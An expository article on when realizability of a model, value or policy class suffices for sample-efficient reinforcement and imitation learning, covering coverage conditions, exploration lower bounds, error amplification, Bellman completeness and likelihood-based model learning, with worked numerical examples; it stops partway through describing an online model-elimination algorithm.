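# Realizability in reinforcement learning and imitation learning: when a class that contains the truth is enough to learn from polynomially many samples

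## What does realizability mean in sequential decision problems?

Realizability is the assumption that a learner's class, the set of candidate answers it starts with, contains the true answer. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In imitation learning, it learns from the behaviour of an expert. In both settings, the true answer can be a description of the environment, a function that scores actions, or a rule for choosing them. For ordinary prediction problems, theorists settled decades ago how much data a learner needs once it has such a class. For sequential problems, the amount depends on which object the class contains, how the learner collects data, and the environment itself, and some cases are still open.

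### The supervised case

In supervised classification a learner receives n independent labelled examples from one unknown distribution and picks a predictor from a class 𝓗. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, trace the whole theory back to one modest fact: a sample reveals the error rate of any fixed predictor. The predictor's share of mistakes on the sample is an average of n independent zero-or-one outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality this average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the true error rate with probability at least 1 − δ. To get the same guarantee for every member of 𝓗 at once, one replaces δ by δ/|𝓗| (the union bound), which adds only ln|𝓗| under the root. A learner that picks the predictor with the fewest mistakes therefore ends up within ε of the best one in the class after

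n = 2 ln(2|𝓗|/δ) / ε²

examples. With a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,500 examples. With a million million candidates it is about 6,300. The logarithm appears because the same examples test every candidate.

This argument does not assume that 𝓗 contains a good predictor. The learner only has to do nearly as well as the best member, however bad that member is, which theorists call agnostic learning. In the realizable case, some member of 𝓗 makes no mistakes. A candidate with error rate above ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so ln(|𝓗|/δ)/ε examples are enough, or 169 in the example with a million candidates. Realizability therefore gives a faster rate in supervised learning but is not necessary for learning. The same holds for infinite classes, where the VC dimension, a measure of how many points the class can label in every possible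 way, replaces ln|𝓗|. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, takes this nearly complete theory as a model of the kind of theory one would like to have for sequential problems.

### The decision process

The standard model of a sequential problem is the finite-horizon Markov decision process. An episode lasts H steps and begins in a state drawn from a fixed distribution. At each step the learner sees the current state x, chooses one of A actions, collects a reward with mean R(x, a), and moves to a next state x′ with probability P(x′ | x, a). The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. We assume without loss of generality that each state belongs to exactly one step, since the state can include the step number.

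A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a distribution over actions, and J(π) is its expected total reward. Its occupancy d^π(x) is the probability that an episode under π passes through x; d^π(x, a) is the probability that it passes through x and takes a there. The value function Q^π(x, a) is the reward that the learner can expect from x onward if it takes a now and follows π afterwards. Some policy π* maximizes these values in every state simultaneously, and Q* is its value function. Q* satisfies an equation that links each step to the next. Define the Bellman operator T, which turns a function f into another function, by

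(T f)(x, a) = R(x, a) + E[ max over a′ of f(x′, a′) ],

where x′ is the random next state and the second term vanishes at the last step. Then Q* = T Q*. Acting optimally means choosing, in each state, an action with the highest Q*.

Much of the literature discounts rewards by a factor γ < 1 at every step instead of fixing a horizon, with 1/(1 − γ) taking the place of H.

### Models, values and policies

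The learner can hold candidates for three different objects, and each gives its own form of realizability.

- Model realizability: a class 𝓜 of environments contains the true transition probabilities and rewards.
- Value realizability, or Q*-realizability: a class 𝓠 of functions of state and action contains Q*.
- Policy realizability: a class Π of policies contains an optimal policy.

The blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* arranges these assumptions in a hierarchy, with a realizable model class the strongest and a realizable policy class the weakest. Given a model class 𝓜, one can compute the optimal value function of each candidate environment and collect the results in a class 𝓠. Every model has exactly one optimal value function, so |𝓠| ≤ |𝓜|, and if 𝓜 contains the true environment then 𝓠 contains Q*. Given 𝓠, one can take the greedy policy for each function f, which picks the action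 with the highest f (with some fixed rule for ties). This yields a class Π with |Π| ≤ |𝓠|, and if 𝓠 contains Q* then Π contains an optimal policy. Realizability does not carry over in the other direction, because a policy does not determine values and values do not determine an environment.

A small example makes the loss of information visible. Let H = 2, with actions a and b and a start state s. From s, action a leads to state u with probability p and to state v otherwise, while action b leads to state w. The first step pays nothing. At the second step, action a pays 0.8 in u, nothing in v and c in w; action b pays nothing in u, 0.8 in v and nothing in w. The optimal values are these:

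| | s | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | c |
| Action b | c | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The probability p does not appear in the table because a learner that acts correctly in both u and v earns 0.8 from either, so Q* does not depend on which one follows. Suppose the learner considers p = 0, ½ or 1 and c = 0.3 or 0.5. Its model class has six members, the induced value class has two (one for each c), and the induced policy class has one, which plays a in s, u and w, and b in v. The learner therefore already knows how to act optimally, even though it does not know the dynamics.

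In the opposite direction, from a value class to the models compatible with it, the set can grow without limit. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in _On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage_, work with the set of all models whose optimal value function lies in a given value class. In the example, p may be any number between 0 and 1, so even a value class with a single member allows infinitely many models. A sample-size bound in terms of log|𝓜| may therefore be useless where one in terms of log|𝓠| would be small.

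Adding candidates to a class never destroys any of the three forms of realizability, as Chen and Jiang (2019) point out for value classes in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. A larger class increases the sample bound only through the logarithm of its size. Adding candidates can, however, destroy Bellman completeness, a stronger requirement that T f lie in 𝓠 for every f in 𝓠.

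### Whose values?

Q*-realizability requires 𝓠 to contain Q*. A much stronger assumption requires 𝓠 to contain Q^π for every policy π. In the example with p = ½ and c = 0.5, one function is enough to satisfy the weaker assumption, but the stronger one needs at least six. The deterministic policies alone produce six different value functions, because Q^π(s, a) can be 0, 0.4 or 0.8, depending on what π does in u and v, and Q^π(s, b) can be 0 or 0.5. The values of bad policies also depend on the dynamics in a way that Q* does not. For example, Q^π(s, a) equals 0.8p for the policy that always plays a.

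Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, assume realizability of Q^π only for policies in a given set Π, and require the values to be linear in known features. They place this assumption between the two extremes, but it implies Q*-realizability only if Π contains an optimal policy. The choice between Q* and Q^π also depends on the type of algorithm. Liu and colleagues observe that theorists usually assume Q*-realizability for methods in the style of Q-learning, which estimate Q* directly, and Q^π-realizability for actor-critic methods, which alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it.

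In imitation learning, the realizability conditions concern the expert, who need not be optimal. Expert-policy realizability means that Π contains the expert's policy, and expert-value realizability means that 𝓠 contains the expert's Q^π. Reward realizability means that a class of reward functions contains the true one, which the learner may never observe. Li studies an interactive version in which the learner can ask for the expert's values at a state and action of its choice. The problem is realizable if the expert's policy lies in Π and agnostic if it does not.

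The hierarchy from values to policies does not hold here. If the expert always plays a, the expert's value function assigns 0.8 to action b in state v and 0 to action a. The greedy policy for that function therefore plays b in v and is better than the expert's policy. A learner who wants to copy the expert cannot infer the expert's behaviour from the expert's values.

### How the learner gets data

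In supervised learning, a sample is a labelled example, but sequential problems allow several kinds of access to the environment. Li's thesis sorts the field's results by kind of access.

| Access | What the learner may do | One sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data (offline, batch) | Only read past transitions, with states and actions from a distribution μ | A transition: state, action, reward, next state |
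| Online | Play whole episodes from the start with any policy | An episode |
| Local simulator | Also return to any state it has already visited and continue from there | A whole or partial episode |
| μ-resets | Play online, and also start from states drawn from an exploratory distribution μ | A whole or partial episode |
| Generative model | Request a reward and next state for any state and action, visited or not | A transition |

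Counting transitions instead of episodes changes a bound by a factor of at most H, so it does not affect whether the bound is polynomial. A generative model is the most powerful of these forms of access, since a learner can use it to imitate a local simulator, and can use a local simulator to play online. With μ-resets, the learner may start in regions it would never have found on its own, but it cannot choose to return to a particular state. A local simulator lets it return to a particular state, but only one it has already reached. Li also studies the combination of the two, under the name hybrid resets.

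The application determines which kind of access is realistic. Jiang and Xie motivate fixed data with clinical treatment, online education and recommendation systems, where people are part of the environment and careless experiments can harm them. Computer games and robot simulators, by contrast, often let the program save a state and reload it. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) mentions Go-Explore, which used such resets to beat the best purely online agents at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* by a wide margin. In the paper's theory, resets are used only during training, and the resulting policy can run without the simulator.

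### Coverage

Whatever the access, data from one part of the environment may say little about another. Coverage conditions put a number on this. The oldest is concentrability. Given a data distribution μ over the states of each step, the concentrability coefficient is

C_conc = the maximum, over policies π in Π and states x, of d^π(x) / μ(x).

In the example with p = ½, suppose that 10% of the second-step data come from u, 40% from v and 50% from w. A policy that plays a at the start reaches u and v with probability ½ each, so the ratios are 0.5/0.1 = 5 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. A policy that plays b always reaches w, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. The coefficient is the largest ratio, 5. If an estimate has an average (non-negative) error of e on the data, its average error along any policy's path is therefore at most 5e. The coefficient enters sample-size bounds through this inequality.

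This is all-policy coverage. Single-policy coverage requires a small ratio only for the policy the learner wants to compete with, usually an optimal one. If half the second-step states in the data are u, half are v and none are w, the all-policy coefficient is infinite, since some policy visits w. The coefficient for the optimal policy, which never visits w, is 1.

With online access there is no μ to assess. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) therefore introduced coverability, the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve in the environment, whether or not the learner knows that distribution. They proved that it equals the number obtained by finding the highest probability with which any policy in Π reaches each state (or state-action pair), adding these probabilities within each step, and taking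 the largest sum. If μ achieves a coefficient C, then every reach probability is at most Cμ(x), and since μ sums to one, the total is at most C. Conversely, a μ proportional to the highest reach probabilities achieves a coefficient equal to their total. In the example, the sum over states is ½ + ½ + 1 = 2, and a data distribution of 25% u, 25% v and 50% w attains it. Counting state-action pairs instead of states changes the result by at most a factor of A.

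Coverability can be small even when an environment has very many states. In a block MDP, a few hidden states govern everything that happens, and each emits observations, such as screen images, that no other hidden state can emit. The chance of seeing a given image is the chance of reaching its hidden state times a factor that doesn't depend on the policy. If we add up each image's highest probability under any policy, the total is therefore at most the number of hidden states, or that number times A if we count actions too. In a full tree, by contrast, every action sequence leads to its own leaf, so for each leaf there is a policy that reaches it with certainty. Coverability then equals the number of leaves, which is exponential in H, and no choice of data distribution gives better coverage.

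Pushforward concentrability is a stricter condition, which Xie and Jiang (2021) adopt from earlier work by Munos in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*. It bounds P(x′ | x, a)/μ(x′) for every state, action and next state, not just for the mixtures of states that policies produce. Averaging this bound over a policy's occupancy shows that it implies ordinary concentrability for every state after the first step (Xie and Jiang bound the start distribution separately). The converse is false. Suppose an episode starts in one of 100 states with equal probability, and each state leads to its own distinct successor under every action. Every policy then spreads evenly over the 100 successors, so data distributed uniformly over them have a concentrability coefficient of 1. But each transition reaches its successor with probability 1, while μ gives that successor probability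 1/100, so the pushforward coefficient is 100.

### What counts as few samples

The learner's task is to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy π̂ such that

J(π̂) ≥ (the highest J(π) among policies π in Π) − ε.

If Π is realizable, the benchmark is the optimal policy. Without that assumption, the problem is agnostic and the benchmark is the best policy in Π. When the learner starts from 𝓜 or 𝓠, Π is the set of policies that class induces.

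Sample complexity is polynomial if the number of samples needed is at most a polynomial in H, A, 1/ε, log(1/δ), the logarithm of the class size, and a coverage coefficient or some other measure of the environment's structure. Xie and Jiang's version allows 1/δ in place of log(1/δ). The number of states must not appear in the polynomial. For infinite classes, a covering number or a dimension replaces the class size, much as in supervised learning.

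The definition needs both the logarithm and the ban on counting states. The class of all deterministic policies is always realizable, but the logarithm of its size is the number of states times log A, and a black-and-white screen of 64 by 64 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states. With a smaller class, a learner with online access can always run each policy separately and keep the best, which takes |Π|/ε² episodes up to logarithmic factors. But even a simple class can be too large for this. There are about 10¹⁵ policies that ignore the state and play a fixed sequence of 50 binary actions. The definition requires a bound polynomial in the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 35.

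## Why is it not enough that the class contains the truth?

No algorithm can achieve such a bound in every environment, even with a realizable model class. The argument that supervised learning needs few samples doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, for two reasons. First, what the learner sees depends on its actions, so an episode may carry no information about most of the candidates. Second, the data contain no correct values to check a value function against, so the learner has to build its targets from its own estimates of future value.

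### Exploration

A learner starts at the root of a binary tree of depth H and goes left or right H times, ending at one of 2ᴴ leaves. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The learner knows everything except which leaf has the reward, so its model class has 2ᴴ members, one of which is the true environment. With H = 30, the natural logarithm of the class size is about 21. A realizable classification problem with a class of that size needs 238 examples for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

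In the tree, an episode that ends at an empty leaf rules out only one candidate, whereas in classification every example tests every candidate. If the rewarding leaf is chosen uniformly at random, n episodes find it with probability at most n/2³⁰, so the learner needs about 537 million episodes for an even chance of finding it and about a billion to be sure.

Noisy rewards make learning even harder. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) consider a problem where every action sequence gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, except for one that does so with probability ½ + ε. They prove that any learner needs on the order of Aᴴ/ε² episodes to find that sequence. With their constants, two actions, H = 30 and ε = 0.1, a learner with 1.5 billion episodes still fails at least a third of the time. The problem has only 2H hidden states,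 a good one and a bad one at each step, and the learner can't tell them apart. The right action leads from one good state to the next, and any wrong action leads to the bad states for the rest of the episode. Theorists call such environments combination locks because the learner gets no sign that its first actions are right.

Even a generative model, which lets the learner query any leaf directly, does not help, because there are still 2ᴴ leaves to query. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the general limit for policy classes. Some classes require on the order of min{Aᴴ, |Π|, SA}/ε² samples even with a generative model, where S is the number of states. Simple strategies come close to each of the three terms, so the limit is nearly tight.

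Every positive result must therefore exclude the tree through a further assumption. One option is to assume coverage, since a bound polynomial in coverability allows exponentially many episodes in a tree. Another is to assume structure, such as a low Bellman rank, an algebraic dimension that is small in many standard models. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) bound the number of episodes in terms of this rank in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, and call the known hard cases "fairly pathological".

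### Error amplification

Even with good coverage, the targets remain a problem. A value-based learner typically works backwards. It estimates the values at the last step from the rewards, then uses those estimates as targets for the step before, and so on back to the first step, with each step adding its own error.

By itself this does little damage. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show that on a deterministic chain the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end. With 100 steps and an error of 0.001 at each, the value at the start is off by 0.1 if all the errors have the same sign, and typically by about 0.01 if they are uncorrelated. Jamieson, in *Linear Function Approximation*, gives a bound for any environment. Let ζₕ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the estimate at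 step h and the Bellman backup of the estimate at step h + 1. The greedy policy then loses at most 2(ζ₁ + … + ζ_H) compared with the optimal policy. The factor of 2 arises because the proof compares the optimal value with the estimate along the optimal policy's path, and then the estimate with the greedy policy's actual value along the greedy policy's path. In each comparison, step h adds at most ζₕ.

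So the total error grows linearly as long as the one-step errors stay small, but realizability does not guarantee that they do. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that repeated regression of this kind can diverge even with unlimited data, exact minimization and a one-parameter linear class that contains the true value function.

A small, similar example shows how this happens. Each step has two states, u and v, and one action, which leads from either state to the next step's v. Only the last step gives rewards, which are noise with mean zero and can be negative, so all true values are 0. Each function in the class assigns θ to u and 2θ to v, with a separate θ for each step. Setting every θ to 0 gives the true values. Half the data at each step come from u and half from v.

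Now suppose that, because of the noise, the estimate for the next step is θ′ instead of 0. The target is then 2θ′ in both u and v. No function in the class except zero takes the same value in both states, so least squares has to compromise. It minimizes

(θ − 2θ′)² + (2θ − 2θ′)²,

which gives θ = 1.2 θ′. The error grows by a fifth at every step. Over 30 steps it grows 237-fold, so that an initial error of 0.001 becomes 0.24. More data shrink the initial error, but only in proportion to 1/√n, so each additional step multiplies the amount of data the learner needs by 1.44. Coverage is not to blame, since the concentrability coefficient is at most 2.

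In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) derive the general formula for linear classes and discounted rewards. Each round of regression multiplies the existing error by γL, where the matrix L depends on the features of the states in the data and of the states that follow them. In the example, L is 1.2. They show that the errors do not blow up if the class can represent every target that arises, or if the data come from a distribution close to that of the policy under evaluation.

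A learner can also avoid building targets from its own estimates by using importance sampling, which needs no value function. As Jia and colleagues describe it, the learner plays uniformly random actions and records the total reward of each episode. To evaluate a deterministic policy π, it multiplies the reward by Aᴴ if all H actions agree with π, counts the episode as zero otherwise, and takes the average. An episode agrees with π with probability 1/Aᴴ, so the average is correct in expectation. The same episodes can be used to evaluate every policy in Π, so the number needed again grows only with the logarithm of the class size. However, the variance is of order Aᴴ, so the method needs on the order of Aᴴ log|Π|/ε² episodes. With two actions, the factor Aᴴ is a tolerable 32 for five steps but about a billion for 30.

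If the data come from some other policy, the factor is Cᴴ, where C is the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. This factor stays below e ≈ 2.72 if C is at most 1 + 1/H, but then the learner can evaluate only policies that barely differ from the one that collected the data.

Jiang and Xie show how wasteful importance sampling can be, using an environment with one state and two actions. A thousand random episodes of 30 steps contain about 15,000 trials of each action, enough to estimate both mean rewards, and therefore the value of any policy. Yet the chance that even one of those episodes plays the first action 30 times in a row is about one in a million. Importance sampling does not use the fact that different action sequences pass through the same state, and in effect treats every environment as a tree. Methods based on value functions do use it, but their errors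 can be amplified.

### Double sampling

Instead of working backwards, a learner could search the class for the function that best satisfies the equation f = T f. Q* satisfies it exactly. The obvious loss is the squared temporal-difference error: the average over the data of

(f(x, a) − r − max over a′ of f(x′, a′))²,

where r and x′ are the observed reward and next state. Minimizing it can select the wrong function even with unlimited data.

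Suppose each state has only one action, and the start state leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. Rewards come only at the second step. If we list the start state's value first, the true value function is (0.5; 0, 1). We can compare it with (0.5; 0.25, 0.75).

| | True: (0.5; 0, 1) | Wrong: (0.5; 0.25, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error, first step | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
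| Expected squared error, second step | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Part due to f ≠ T f | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Part due to variance | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The true function predicts 0.5 at the start, which is the best possible prediction, but the next value is always 0 or 1, so the prediction is off by 0.5 every time. The wrong function moves the two later values closer together, which reduces the variance at the first step by more than it increases the error at the second.

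Ordinary regression also has a variance term, but it comes from label noise, which is the same for every predictor and so doesn't affect which one has the lowest expected loss. In the temporal-difference error, the candidate function appears in both the prediction and the target, so its loss can be lower because it makes the target less variable.

Jiang and Xie trace the diagnosis to Baird, who in 1995 proposed drawing two independent next states from the same state and action. Multiplying the two differences, instead of squaring one, gives an expected value of (f − T f)², with no variance term. In the example, the true function's two differences are each +0.5 or −0.5, independently, so their product averages zero. But the learner needs a simulator to draw the second next state, because with fixed data or ordinary online access it may never see the same state twice in a large environment.

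Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by averaging the differences without squaring them. This leaves no variance term, but errors of opposite sign can cancel. In the example, both functions have an average error of zero at each step, which is harmless because the wrong function still gives the start state its correct value.

### Bellman completeness

Value-based theory usually addresses this by assuming Bellman completeness, which means that for every function f in the class at step h + 1, the backup T f belongs to the class at step h. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) traces the assumption to Munos and Szepesvári's 2008 analysis of fitted value iteration, where it controls how errors spread from one iteration to the next.

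The assumption works together with a change in the loss. Hold f fixed as the estimate for the next step and let a second function g predict the targets y = r + max over a′ of f(x′, a′). For a given state and action, the mean of y is (T f)(x, a), by the definition of T. The difference y − T f therefore averages zero, the cross term in the square vanishes, and

E[(g − y)²] = E[(g − T f)²] + E[(T f − y)²].

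The last term is the variance that caused the problem. It depends on f, which is fixed while the learner chooses g, so it adds the same amount to the loss of every g. The g with the smallest loss is therefore the one closest to T f. If the class contains T f, the regression is realizable, and its error is small given enough data covering the relevant states. Later rounds have no systematic misfit to amplify, and one-step errors add up instead of multiplying.

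A learner that searches the whole class at once can use the same idea to correct the loss. The correction, which Jiang and Xie credit to Antos and colleagues, takes the squared temporal-difference error of f and subtracts the smallest error that any g in the class achieves on the targets built from f. In the example, the true function scores 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For the wrong function, the best g is (0.5; 0, 1), with an error of 0.0625, so the score is 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625. The true function now has the lower score. The class containing only these two functions is complete, yet minimizing the uncorrected loss over it selects the wrong one. The online algorithm GOLF, which a later section explains, uses this correction.

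Completeness implies realizability. At the last step, the backup of any function is the reward function, which equals Q* at that step, so the class must contain it. The class must then contain the backup of Q* at the last step, which is Q* one step earlier, and so on back to the first step.

The converse fails, and completeness can depend on parts of the environment that do not affect Q*. In the two-step example of the previous section, action a leads from s to u with probability p and to v otherwise, and the optimal value is 0.8 in both u and v. The class that contains only Q* is complete, because T Q* = Q*. Suppose we add a function g that agrees with Q* except that it assigns 0.4 instead of 0.8 to action a in state u. The backup of g assigns 0.8 − 0.4p to action a in s. If p = 0, this is 0.8, and the two-member class is complete. If p = ½, it is 0.6, which neither function assigns to action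 a in s, so adding g makes the class incomplete. The class contains the same Q* in both cases, so a learner could know Q* exactly and still be unable to tell whether its class is complete.

*An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls completeness a "strange assumption", with some reason. In supervised learning, replacing a class that fits badly with a richer one should improve the best available fit or leave it unchanged. But a richer value class may be further from complete, which makes it hard to choose between classes, as Jiang and Xie point out. One usually cannot check completeness beforehand either, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The assumption is less arbitrary for a learner that starts from a realizable model class, because it can construct a complete value class from the models, as the next section explains.

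Completeness also does not help with exploration. In the binary tree, the optimal value functions of all 2ᴴ candidate environments form a complete class at each step, but the learner still has to try the leaves one at a time.

### Does completeness hold in practice?

A neural network class is almost certainly not exactly complete. In practice, it matters whether the class can approximate the backups that arise during training well enough, and the experimental evidence on this is mixed.

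The most favourable evidence comes from *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019). They ran fitted Q-iteration without sampling error on eight environments small enough to compute Q* exactly, and compared the result with the best approximation to Q* that the same network could represent. The difference shows how much accuracy is lost by regressing onto the learner's own estimates. It was often large for small networks and minor for large ones, and training diverged in only 0.9% of the experiments. But a large network can represent nearly any function on so few states, and the class of all functions is always complete.

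Wang and colleagues tested the opposite situation, with features good enough for the target but not necessarily for anything else. On six standard control tasks, they trained a network, took its final policy as the one to evaluate, and used its last hidden layer as features for a linear class. They then estimated the policy's value from a million of its own transitions plus data from other policies. Adding the other policies' data usually made the estimates worse. On the Hopper task, where the values averaged about 320, the error of one standard method rose from 2.2 to 16.9 after they added two million transitions from random play. When the extra data came from weaker policies, the error of fitted Q-iteration exceeded 1,000 in 9 of 24 cases, and in some it grew exponentially with the number of rounds. This happened even though they used the true values to choose the regularization. The pattern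 matches what the u-and-v example predicts, although the experiment does not measure completeness directly.

If missing closure is the cause, training the features for closure should help. *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) describes a method that trains features for both approximate completeness and good coverage. Its value estimates were better than those from earlier feature-learning methods, and they got worse when either aim was removed.

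*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), however, reports a test in which larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. The task was a chain of 256 to 4,096 states, in which one action moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered all states evenly, so exploration played no role. Q-learning with one-step targets reached about the same temporal-difference error as a version with 64-step targets, but its values were much further from Q*, and their error increased with distance from the end. This is compatible with the results of Fu and colleagues, because even when a network can represent every backup closely, the remaining one-step errors can add up to a large error over thousands of steps.

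## When is a realizable model class enough?

A learner can test a model directly against data, because the model gives a probability for each possible reward and next state, and the learner observes which ones occur. Unlike the target used to test a value function, this observation doesn't depend on the candidate being tested, so double-sampling bias doesn't arise and the learner doesn't need Bellman completeness. The learner still needs good coverage.

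### Maximum likelihood

The usual score for a model is its log-likelihood, the sum of log P_M(r, x′ | x, a) over the observed transitions. In the double-sampling example of the previous section, the start state leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. A model that gives the second state probability q scores ½ ln q + ½ ln(1 − q) per transition on average. This average is −0.69 for the true value q = ½ and −0.84 for q = ¼. The randomness of the transition contributes the same −0.69 to every candidate's score, and the rest comes from the candidate's error. With enough data, the true model therefore has the highest score.

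Theorists measure the remaining error by the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions,

D²(P, Q) = the sum over outcomes of (√P − √Q)²,

which is 0 if they agree and 2 if they have no outcome in common. Let M̂ be the model in 𝓜 with the highest likelihood on n independent transitions. If 𝓜 contains the true model M*, then with probability at least 1 − δ

average over the data distribution of D²(M̂, M*) ≤ 2 ln(|𝓜|/δ) / n.

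*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives the guarantee in this form and traces it to Wong and Shen's 1995 work. With a million models, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0034. Some authors define the distance with a factor of ½, which makes the bound 0.0017.

Suppose a wrong model M has average squared distance e from the truth. For each observed transition, the square root of the ratio of M's probability to the true probability has mean 1 − e/2, so the product over n transitions has mean at most exp(−ne/2). By Markov's inequality, this also bounds the probability that M's likelihood reaches that of the true model M*. If e exceeds the bound above, this probability is below δ/|𝓜|, so by a union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, no such model's likelihood reaches that of M*. Only the last step uses realizability. Because the class contains M*, the model with the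 highest likelihood does at least as well as M*, so it cannot be one of the models ruled out. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more general proof that also covers infinite classes.

### From model error to value error

A learner cares about the model's error only through its effect on the values of policies. The simulation lemma makes the connection. Let J_M(π) be the value that model M predicts for policy π, and V_M(x′) the reward it predicts from x′ onward under π. Then J_M(π) − J(π) is the sum over steps h of

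E[ (mean of r + V_M(x′) according to M) − (true mean of r + V_M(x′)) ],

where the outer expectation runs over the states and actions that π reaches at step h in the true environment. To prove it, replace the model's first transition by the true one. The change this makes is the term for h = 1. What remains is the gap between predicted and true value at the second step, averaged over the true distribution of second-step states, and the same replacement applies there. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, prove the lemma for each model's own optimal policy, and the argument is the same for any other.

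In the two-step example of the first section, suppose action a leads to u with probability 0.5, but the model assigns this probability 0.6. Under the policy that always plays a, u is worth 0.8 and v is worth 0, so the model overestimates the policy's value by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Under the optimal policy, u and v are worth the same, so the model's error doesn't affect its estimate of that policy's value.

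Since values lie between 0 and 1, each term of the sum is at most the average Hellinger distance D along the path of π. But the likelihood guarantee is about averages over the data, and this is where coverage enters. If the concentrability coefficient for state-action pairs is C, the average of D² along any policy's path is at most C times its average over the data. With n independent transitions from each step, the proof above bounds the sum of the H data averages by 2 ln(|𝓜|/δ)/n, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

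|J_M̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ √( 2HC ln(|𝓜|/δ) / n ).

For H = 10, C = 5 and the million models, the bound is 0.41 with 10,000 transitions per step, which is too loose to be informative for a reward between 0 and 1, and 0.041 with a million. A learner that plays the optimal policy of M̂ loses at most twice the bound, because M̂ can overestimate the value of that policy and underestimate the value of the best one, each by at most the bound. So the learner comes within ε of optimal with n = 8HC ln(|𝓜|/δ)/ε² transitions per step, or about 670,000 for ε = 0.1. A realizable model class and coverage of all policies are therefore enough when the data is fixed.

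### Covering only one policy

If the data leave out part of the environment, the best-fitting model can be badly wrong there. Suppose the second-step data in the example come from u and v but never from w, and the class allows the reward in w to be 0.3 or 0.9. Both values fit the data equally well, so the learner may pick 0.9 when the true reward is 0.3. It then plays b at the start and gets 0.3 instead of 0.8.

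A pessimistic learner avoids this. *Model-Based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses a pessimistic algorithm that Uehara and Sun proposed in 2021. The algorithm keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within a small multiple of ln(|𝓜|/δ) of the maximum. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. In the example, b is worth 0.3 in the worst case and a is worth 0.8, so the learner plays a.

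With high probability, the true model is among those kept. The chosen policy's true value is then at least its worst-case value, which is at least the worst-case value of any target policy π. The simulation lemma shows that the worst-case value of π falls short of J(π) only by the model error along π's own path. So the data need to cover only the policy the learner wants to compete with. Wang and colleagues also define coverage by comparing each candidate's error on the target's path with its error on the data, so a poorly covered state does no harm if every candidate is accurate there.

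### A complete value class from models

Chen and Jiang reach a similar conclusion without using likelihood at all, by turning the model class into value classes. Write Q*_M for the optimal value function of model M and T_M for its Bellman operator. From 𝓜 the learner builds

𝓕 = all functions Q*_M, and 𝓖 = all functions T_M Q*_M′,

with M and M′ ranging over 𝓜. If M* is in 𝓜, then 𝓕 contains Q*. For every f in 𝓕, the true backup of f is in 𝓖, because the true operator is one of the T_M. This is completeness of 𝓖 relative to 𝓕, which is all that the corrected squared loss of the previous section needs if the second function g comes from 𝓖. The logarithms of the two class sizes are at most ln|𝓜| and 2 ln|𝓜|, or 13.8 and 27.6 for a million models.

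In the two-step example with six models, 𝓕 is the two-member value class from the first section. 𝓖 has four members, since each combines one model's reward in w with another model's value of going to w.

Chen and Jiang assume discounted rewards and data that covers all policies. Their bound is of order C ln(|𝓜|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴) transitions for a loss of ε times the largest possible value. This is not much better than the bound for maximum likelihood, but it shows that a realizable model class removes the need for a separate completeness assumption. It also makes it harder to prove that a realizable value class is not enough. Such proofs usually construct a family of hard environments in which the logarithm of the family's size is small, but a learner that knows the family can use it as 𝓜 and succeed.

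### Online learning and the witness rank

An online learner has to collect its own data, and in the binary tree no algorithm can do so efficiently even with a realizable model class. Sun and colleagues therefore look for a property of the environment and class that makes exploration tractable. Their algorithm keeps a set of surviving models, at first all of 𝓜, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick the surviving model with the highest predicted value and play its optimal policy.
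2. If the average reward agrees with the prediction to within ε/2, return this policy.
3. Otherwise, find a step h at which the model's prediction of r + V_M(x′) is too high by at least ε/4H on average.
4. Play the policy again with a random action at step h, and eliminate every surviving model whose predictions there differ too much from what happens.

The true model survives with high probability, so the highest predicted value is at least the value of the optimal policy. If the policy's actual value is close to its predicted value, the policy is close to optimal. Otherwise, the simulation lemma guarantees that step 3 finds an h.

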